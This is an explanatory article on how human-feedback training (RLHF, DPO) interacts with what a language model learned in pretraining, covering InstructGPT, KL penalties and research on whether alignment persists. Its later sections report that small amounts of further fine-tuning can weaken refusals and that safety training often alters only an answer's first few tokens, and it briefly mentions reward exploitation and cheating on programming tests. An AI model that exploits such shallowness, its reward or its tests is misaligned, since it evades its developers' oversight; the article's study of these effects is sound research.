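# Human feedback against pretraining: whether preference training overrides what a language model learned from text, and what it costs

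## What do pretraining and human feedback each teach a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model, which imitates that text, including the parts that nobody wants from an assistant. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training, in which people write example answers or judge which of two answers is better, and further training moves the model towards what they approve. The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model is trained to predict people's judgements and the language model learns to write answers that the second model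 scores highly.

### Pretraining

Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

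Learning to predict text teaches a model a great deal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a grasp of multiplication, and that predicting the moves of chess games requires knowing the rules. To sensibly continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, the model has to represent what each of them wants. They compare a base model to an author with a large cast of characters, or "personas", drawn from real people, fiction and depictions of AI.

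The penalty does not distinguish truth from error, or courtesy from abuse. An insult is a good prediction in a forum thread that has turned nasty, and so is a superstition that many people have written down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls false answers learned this way imitative falsehoods and distinguishes them from failures to learn. GPT-3, for example, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the right answer is 152,643). Better learning should correct that sort of mistake but make imitative falsehoods more common. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

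Lin and colleagues wrote questions to catch misconceptions and threw out many that GPT-3 consistently got right. On the resulting 817 questions, the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, gave true answers 58% of the time, against 94% for a person. Because of how the questions were chosen, the 58% doesn't measure how often the model is truthful in ordinary use. Within most model families, the largest models did worst. This trend is more informative than the 58%, though it too could partly reflect odd wording that large models handle badly.

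Developers exercise some judgement about sources during pretraining. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), 60% of the mix came from a filtered archive of web pages called Common Crawl, 22% from a more selective web collection, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. The developers sampled the better sources more often, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. This weighting doesn't teach the model which voice to use when a person asks a question, or even that a question calls for an answer.

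In an example from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a prompt asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts the pattern the text would follow on a random web page. A page with one such request may well be a list of them.

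### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained further on human judgements and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The models have since been superseded, but the procedure became standard in the field. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in general as the same cycle of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising against it.

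About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model, and over 96% were in English. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and reversed the order for the final evaluation. The labels therefore reflect OpenAI's priorities as well as the contractors' own taste.

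#### Example answers

Training began with example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors. GPT-3 learned to imitate these by the same next-token objective as before, applied to different text. This is supervised fine-tuning. For the moon-landing prompt, a contractor might write two short sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon in a rocket and walked around on it. (The material for the moon landing here and in the next two steps is an illustration.)

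#### Comparisons

Models then wrote four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. Four answers about the moon landing, for example, might include a short clear one, a correct one full of words like "trajectory", one that invents a meeting with aliens, and one that drifts into a list of other questions. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. Each pair is a preference label, a record that a person found one answer better than the other.

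#### The reward model

The labels serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a language model with 6 billion parameters for this. The formula that connects scores to choices is one that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the penalty, −log P, for the choices the contractors made. If they preferred the short clear answer to the one about trajectories, and the reward model already scores it two points higher, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores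 barely change. If the model scores it two points lower, the penalty is 2.13 and the scores shift more.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Bradley-Terry also gives each answer a single score for everybody, so it turns disagreement into a narrow gap between scores and can't represent two groups of people who want different things. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and because of cost, most comparisons went to a single person. The reward model still predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%, both close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

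The score estimates approval, and people approve of things they have failed to check. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

#### Reinforcement learning

The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage and treat it as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy in small steps, making answers that score better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 such answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored all of them in place of the contractors.

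A policy that chases the score alone can end up in strange places. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive special characters among the results. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, the reference model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence:

KL = the average, over answers y that the policy writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

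where π_ref is the reference model. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If the policy's answers are typically ten times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. Because the average runs over the policy's own answers, the penalty falls hardest on text that the reference model would hardly ever write. It is mild on omissions: a policy that dropped half of the reference model's answers (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion would pay only 0.7 nats.

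Training maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the penalty coefficient. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so 50 nats of drift would cancel out one point of score. The reference model was GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the example answers, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a model that had learned from internet text and then from the contractors' examples, rather than to the base model. In the final version, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining text into this step to protect abilities that would otherwise have declined.

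After this training, the model's reply to the moon-landing prompt begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and continues with a clause about sending the pictures back to Earth.

### How little data it took

Pretraining is much larger than training on human feedback. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while the human feedback included rankings for 33,000 prompts, or some hundreds of thousands of ranked pairs. People also wrote short example answers. The average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report imply that these totaled roughly 620,000 tokens, or one for every 480,000 tokens of pretraining. The difference in computation was smaller. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion operations per second), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the final InstructGPT model took 60.

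Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Some evidence supports this. When GPT-3 had a prefix with examples of instruction-following, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%, so prompting alone recovers part of the gain. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its feedback data. Even so, 71% is a clear margin, though better prompting might narrow it, since the prefix came from a contest in which two of the researchers spent only an hour each.

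In a test of toxic language, human feedback made a model more responsive to instructions but no less toxic by default. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete sentences and scored the results with an automatic tool, on which higher numbers mean more toxic text. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.231 with no instruction, 0.233 when asked to be polite and respectful, and 0.285 when asked for biased and offensive language. The largest InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, scored 0.234, 0.196 and 0.400 under the same three conditions.

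Marks and colleagues propose a broader version of the same idea, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant". They are unsure how complete this account is.

### Skipping the reward model, or replacing it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of the score r(A) it puts

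β × log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x))

so that an answer's "score" is how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Training on a label then widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one directly. The penalty coefficient survives in a new role. To predict a choice with 73% confidence the policy needs a gap of one point, which means 10 nats of relative change in the log-probabilities at β = 0.1 and only 2 nats at β = 0.5. A small β again allows more movement. Since the formula looks only at the gap, DPO can satisfy it while the preferred answer itself becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes a common patch, an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred text likely in absolute terms.

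Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers keeps the training loop of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function, such as a program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs code against tests. The model is then rewarded for correctness as the check defines it, rather than for human approval. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models, and notes that several recent training recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a reference model. The method needs tasks with checkable answers. No program can verify an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

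### What "heavy weight" can mean

To put heavy weight on new labels can mean several different things, with different effects.

The most direct way to give human feedback more weight is to use a small penalty coefficient, β. Its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can constrain the model tightly in one project and loosely in another. β can also change during training. Lambert recounts that the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β by up to 2% per step to hold the divergence there, so the target determined the penalty's weight.

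More training steps also give human feedback more influence on the model. The policy normally starts out identical to the reference model and moves away from it during training, so stopping early limits the drift whatever β is. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds of updates. Without a penalty on drift, the length of the run is one of the few limits left.

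Collecting more labels makes the reward model a better estimate of what the raters prefer, but does not change how strongly training pushes the policy toward higher reward.

Repeating the same labels is a poor substitute for new ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that several passes through the comparisons quickly made the reward model overfit, memorising its training pairs and predicting new ones worse. Even a single pass could cause overfitting if they shuffled all the pairs together, because an answer ranked among nine appears in eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. In contrast, when they trained the language model on example answers for 16 passes, its predictions of unseen example answers got worse after the first pass, but people's ratings of its output kept improving.

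Finally, a developer can apply the labels when the model answers, without training the policy. In best-of-n, the model draws n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n gives the labels more weight. If one answer in 20 is the kind that the reward model scores highest, a single draw produces one 5% of the time, best-of-16 returns one 56% of the time, and best-of-64 returns one 96% of the time. Best-of-n can only select from what the model already writes, so an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never turn up among 64 draws.

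## How strong must feedback be to outweigh a pretrained tendency?

In RLHF, a response's lead in score has to overcome the reference model's initial odds against it, and the penalty coefficient β determines how large a lead is needed for given odds. An exact formula gives the optimum of the standard training objective. Real training only approaches that optimum, but the formula gives a first estimate of how much feedback is enough.

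### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = average of r(x,y) over the policy's answers − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y. Among all possible probability distributions over answers, the best one is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, so the probabilities add up to one.

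The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for any reward that has an upper limit. Writing out the KL divergence and taking out a factor of −β turns the objective into

J(π) = −β × average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β]

By the definition of π\*, the sum log π_ref + r/β equals log π\* + log Z. Substituting this gives

J(π) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*)

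The first term is the same for every policy. The second contains a KL divergence, which is zero if π and π\* are identical and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest only at π\*.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* shows that, at the optimum, r − β × log(π/π_ref) is the same for every answer to a prompt. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this as a test. If the value differs between answers, training has not reached the optimum. DPO uses the same relation to calculate an answer's score from its probabilities under π and π_ref. DPO only compares two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels out.

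### A worked example

Suppose the reference model is asked what happens if you smash a mirror. It answers seven years of bad luck (answer A) 99% of the time and mentions just broken glass (answer B) the other 1%. Raters prefer B, and the reward model scores it one point higher than A. The optimum depends on β as follows.

| β | Factor for a one-point lead | Probability of B | KL divergence (nats) |
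|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.22 | 99 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, because in that range the penalty for switching entirely to B falls below the one point that B adds in reward. The switch takes 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100). At β = 0.5 the penalty for it is 2.3 points, so the optimum moves only slightly. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points, so the switch is worthwhile.

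In general, B becomes more likely than A when B's lead in score, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the pretrained odds against B. Here the odds are 99 to 1 and their logarithm is about 4.6, so the two answers are equally likely when β is 1/4.6, or about 0.22.

A small β also exaggerates the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point reward lead for B means that raters choose B 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of B by the same 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 22,026. If raters chose B only 52.5% of the time, the lead would be 0.1 points, which at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would still raise B from 1% to 60%. A difference of 0.1 points could easily be an error in the reward model, and a small β magnifies errors as much as real preferences. This is one reason quality can fall when a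 policy moves far from its reference model.

### Feedback as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to add up to one. In this reading, the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. In the mirror example, the prior odds are 99 to 1 for bad luck, and the evidence favors broken glass by 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5, or 22,026 to 1 at β = 0.1.

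Korbak and his co-authors use this to argue that the penalty is more than a technical fix. Without it, the objective is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. They also note that methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to produce repetitive text. They conclude that the benefit comes from matching the target.

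The equivalence follows from algebra, but whether the prior should carry any weight is a separate question. The 99% for bad luck reflects how often people write the superstition down, and a rater's approval is not evidence of truth in the ordinary sense either. A developer who only wants the single best answer, or who can reward variety directly, has less reason to balance feedback against internet text.

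The Bayesian reading also does not determine β. In RLHF the developer chooses how much weight the evidence gets, whereas in ordinary inference that weight depends on how the evidence arose. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices. It also does not explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

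### Rare answers, impossible answers and ties

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, its probability is still zero at the optimum, whatever its score, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice the problem is answers with very low probability.

For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, a one-point lead wins only if β is below 0.072, compared with 0.22 for the 1% answer. Exact wordings are far less likely than that. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 10% has a probability of one in 10^100, so β would have to be below 0.0043. It is therefore much easier to raise the probability of a broad kind of answer that the model already gives in many wordings than to make the model produce one specific text.

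The unwanted answer doesn't vanish either. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still predicts bad luck about once in 220 answers.

If two answers have the same score, their factors are equal and the ratio between their probabilities stays where the reference model put it. Dymetman works through the case of a reward that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If five possible answers have reference probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct, the optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the correct answers and 0% for the others as β shrinks towards zero. The ratios among the correct answers don't change, because giving the labels more weight cannot shift the optimum's relative probabilities for answers that the labels score equally.

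### What the formula leaves out

#### The size of a point

The formula needs scores on a known scale. The Bradley-Terry model sets that scale by how consistently raters choose one answer over another, not by how much the choice matters. A trivial improvement that every rater notices therefore produces a wider score gap than a serious error that half of them miss.

Developers also adjust the reward model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to apply RLHF to a pretrained language model. It scaled the scores so that the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the paper's β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles, each nat of divergence from the reference model therefore lowered the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the zero point but did not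 standardize the variance, so its β of 0.02 is not directly comparable.

Developers find β by trial and error. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, OpenAI researchers report choosing it "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a divergence they considered reasonable, and they used 0.02 for most runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with different values, and people rated the answers best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2.

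#### Training that stops short

Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the optimum. They used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and replaced human raters with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which rewarded text for being positive. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy still received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence from the reference model. Further training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at high divergences because it would have required too many draws.

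The same shortage of draws affects training, which can only reward answers that the policy has produced. InstructGPT's 256,000 training answers come to about eight per prompt. If the policy didn't change during training, an answer with a probability of 1% would have only an 8% chance of appearing among eight draws. The formula may give such an answer 99% of the probability at a small β, but the policy would have to produce it before training could reward it.

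The point at which training stops can also matter more than β. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit.

#### One set of parameters for all prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, but the same parameters produce the model's answers to every prompt. Feedback about mirrors may therefore also change what the model writes about black cats. This is how a rare answer can become common on a prompt where the policy never sampled it. Feedback can also cause unwanted changes on other prompts in the same way.

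The optimum may also be a distribution that no setting of the parameters can produce. With a small β, the policy that scores best among those the model can produce may then be a poor one. In a second example with the same five answers, Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, while the second is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, although the first is much closer to the ideal.

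#### A reference model that has already changed

The reference model has usually been trained further since pretraining, as it was for InstructGPT. For their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. The odds in the formula therefore already reflect this earlier training. Suppose that a base model mentions broken glass once in 10,000 answers, and that fine-tuning on example answers raises this to 20%. A one-point lead would need a β below 0.11 to outweigh the base model's tendency, but a β below 0.72 would be enough with the fine-tuned model. The human comparisons would then account for only part of the total change from the base model.

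### Holding the divergence at a target

Since β doesn't settle how far a policy moves, a developer can fix the distance and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore used a controller, which updated β after each batch of answers:

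error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the limit applies and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy has more freedom to diverge. The limit prevents sudden swings in β, which needs at least 35 updates to double.

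The target KL divergence from the reference model was 10 nats for a task in which raters rewarded positive and happy continuations of a story, and 6 nats for one in which they rewarded vivid description. Making an answer certain requires a divergence equal to the logarithm of one over its reference probability, so 10 nats would be enough to make the policy always write an answer that the reference model writes once in 22,000 times. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. The same target would allow less change per token in a longer answer.

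A target also removes the problem of scale. If every score doubles, the controller can settle at twice the β and arrive at the same policy. The developer still has to choose the size of the target, which depends on what they want to keep from pretraining. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they wanted to preserve some of the pretrained tendency.

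Lambert traces the idea of adjusting the penalty during training to the original 2017 version of PPO. One variant doubled or halved β, the penalty's weight, to keep the KL divergence near a target. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Both a fixed penalty and a controller need a value for the KL divergence, which nobody can compute exactly because it is a sum over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Developers instead estimate the divergence by averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over a sample of the policy's answers.

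This estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the mirror example at β = 0.5, the true divergence is 0.08 nats. An answer about broken glass contributes 1.94 and an answer about bad luck contributes −0.06. A batch of 16 answers has a nearly one in three chance of including none about broken glass. The estimate is then negative, which is impossible for a real KL divergence.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) proposed a less variable estimate. Each answer contributes ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). This quantity is never negative and has the same average as the simple estimate. Schulman tested both estimates on a pair of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single draw was 20 times the true value for the simple estimate and 1.4 times for the new one. When the true divergence was 0.5, the advantage was smaller, with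 ratios of 2 and 1.7.

A good estimate of the divergence can still push the model in the wrong direction. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared subtracting the penalty from the reward with adding it to the loss, the quantity that training lowers by adjusting the parameters. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gives the right adjustments on average. If the developer adds the same estimate to the loss, its effect on the parameters averages out to zero, so the penalty only adds noise, whatever the value of β.

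When Schulman's estimate is placed in the loss, as is common in training reasoning models, training is stable, but the penalty is not quite the one in the formula. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with a β of 0.05. With the simple estimate in the reward, the model scored 64.0% on a mathematics test and 50.8% on college physics. With Schulman's estimate in the loss, it scored 61.3% and 42.9%. Two projects that report the same β may therefore be applying penalties of different strength. These tasks had checkable answers, and the differences could be larger or smaller with human preferences.

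## Does feedback training remove a pretrained behaviour or only make it rarer?

According to the formula for the optimum, feedback makes an unwanted answer rarer but never impossible. With β = 0.1 in the smashed-mirror example, a service that answered the question 10 million times would still repeat the superstition about 45,000 times. Testing cannot easily distinguish a very rare behaviour from one that is gone. If the behaviour appears in none of 300 test answers, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is still about 1% (three divided by the number of answers).

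More of a behaviour can also survive than its low frequency suggests. The model may keep the internal mechanisms that produce it, so that a little further training brings it back, or it may behave well only in the kinds of situation that the feedback covered. Experiments since 2024 give some support to both possibilities, but the most general theory of why old behaviour persists rests on weak assumptions.

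### The elasticity theory

That theory comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). The paper calls a model elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than post-training did, can return its behaviour close to what it was before post-training. It divides elasticity into resistance, the tendency of pretrained models to keep their original distribution of answers, and rebound, the tendency of post-trained models to return to that distribution quickly when later training pushes in the opposite direction.

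The theory treats a language model as a compression program. With a good coding scheme, a text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Better prediction therefore means shorter files. Ji and colleagues consider one model that compresses three datasets together: a large one, D1, which stands for pretraining text; a smaller one, D2, which stands for the alignment data used in post-training; and a very small later one, D3. The model's probability for any text is the average of the three datasets' own probabilities, weighted by size:

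p(text) = (|D1| × p1 + |D2| × p2 + |D3| × p3) / (|D1| + |D2| + |D3|)

Let k be the size of D1 divided by the size of D2, let l be the size of D3 divided by the size of D2, and let γ1 and γ2 be normalised measures of how well the model compresses D1 and D2. The theorem holds when k is very large and l very small:

dγ2/dl = Θ(k × dγ1/dl)

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As D3 grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. For GPT-3 and the contractors' example answers, k would be about 480,000.

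Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so a spring a thousand times stiffer stretches a thousandth as far. Stiffness represents a dataset's size, and stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The pretraining dataset is much larger, so it is the stiff spring, and a disturbance mostly affects what the model learned from the alignment data.

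### What the theorem assumes

Developers train on one dataset after another rather than on all the data together, and the order matters. If each dataset's influence were proportional to its size, the contractors' example answers would have had almost no effect, yet fine-tuning on them visibly changed how GPT-3 responded to requests. Recent training evidently has more influence than its share of the data, and the theorem has no term for this. The same effect could explain why later training undoes alignment so easily, in which case the size of the pretraining dataset might matter little.

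The factor of k also depends on how the datasets overlap. Suppose there are a million pretraining documents, 1,000 alignment documents and 10 new ones, with no text in common. Adding the new documents lowers the model's probability for every older document by the same 0.001%, whichever dataset it came from. The theorem's large difference comes from assuming that all three datasets spread their probability over the same set of texts, independently of each other and following a heavy-tailed curve called a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution the main limitation of their theory.

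The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. It defines the normalised measure as a constant minus the compression rate, where a lower rate means a shorter file, so a rise in the measure should mean better compression. However, the text describes a rise as deterioration, while the proof uses the definition as printed. The factor of k does not depend on the sign, but the claim that alignment is what the model loses needs support from experiments.

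### Is going back easier than going forward?

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split each dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a base model on them in turn, and saved a copy after each part. Each copy then answered prompts held out from training. The researchers trained copy 1 on copy 2's answers (a step forward) and copy 2 on copy 1's answers (a step back), compared the training losses, and did the same for the other pairs. The base models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The datasets were Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA and BeaverTails (safety).

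Going back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. The table gives the two largest and two smallest gaps.

| Dataset and base model | Copies | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama 3 8B | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Alpaca, Llama 2 7B | 1 and 3 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| BeaverTails, Llama 2 13B | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

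On the safety data, which matter most for the argument, six of the nine gaps were under 3%.

Differences in how hard the answers are to predict could produce this pattern without any resistance. Training loss comes partly from the unpredictability of the text, which no model can avoid, and partly from the mismatch between the model and the text. The forward and backward losses are measured on different sets of answers. If copy 3 writes more varied answers than copy 1, its answers are harder for any model to predict, and the forward loss will be higher. Researchers could check this by measuring each copy's loss on its own answers and subtracting it. Ji and colleagues report no such correction.

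Another possible explanation is that copy 2 developed out of copy 1, so training it on copy 1's answers returns it to a state it has already been in. That would make the step back easier even if pretraining had no influence on it. All the comparisons are between stages of fine-tuning, and none involves training a model back to the base model's own answers.

### Does old behaviour rebound?

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite. In one version, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. After each stage, the models continued the opening words of a review, and a classifier counted the positive continuations. Another version used safe and unsafe answers instead of reviews.

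The models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, fell faster when the negative training began, and ended up more negative than the others. After the first steep drop, the decline levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the drop as rebound and the levelling off as resistance, since by then the model was close to its pretrained distribution again. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama trained on more text (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The pattern also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first and then positive ones.

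Most learning curves start steeply and then level off, so the shape alone is weak evidence of a return to the base model. The fact that the curves cross is more interesting, because a model that starts further from the target would not normally overtake the others. But 10,000 positive reviews also teach a model a lot about writing film reviews, so it may then only need to switch the sentiment. Larger models and those with more pretraining tend to learn anything from fewer examples, which could explain the effects of scale. Because the negative reviews taught the opposite behaviour directly, this design cannot show whether the model returned to its base behaviour or quickly learned something new.

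Later training on an unrelated task gives a cleaner test. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four post-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour before and after, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and bias. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, ignoring direction, and individual changes ranged from −26 to +18 points. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 28 improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same.

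If fine-tuning had simply made the models revert towards their base versions, most of the measures would probably have got worse, because developers had earlier trained the models to do well on many of them. The even split looks more like general disturbance. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a model to improve its mathematics may weaken its refusals without meaning to. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers caused much smaller shifts, averaging 1.53 points, and 47 of the 60 combinations stayed statistically equivalent to the starting model.

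Almost all of Ji and colleagues' evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. DPO appears only in an appendix, as the reversing step, and none of the experiments uses a reward model trained on human labels. How much this matters depends on which stage of post-training produces the behaviour. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described applying only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the production versions on tests of refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Most of the safety-related behaviour in these models therefore came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added little. The team was surprised and warned against assuming that this holds for other model families.

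### How deep the change goes

Training that changes only a small part of an answer leaves more of the old behaviour in place. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. They differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that, because the chat models had mainly learned to open with a refusal.

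A refusal needs little more than that, because base models have already learned from internet text how refusals continue. Qi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 base model harmful requests, and about 69% of its answers were harmful. When they started its answer with the words "I cannot fulfill", the rate fell to about 5%.

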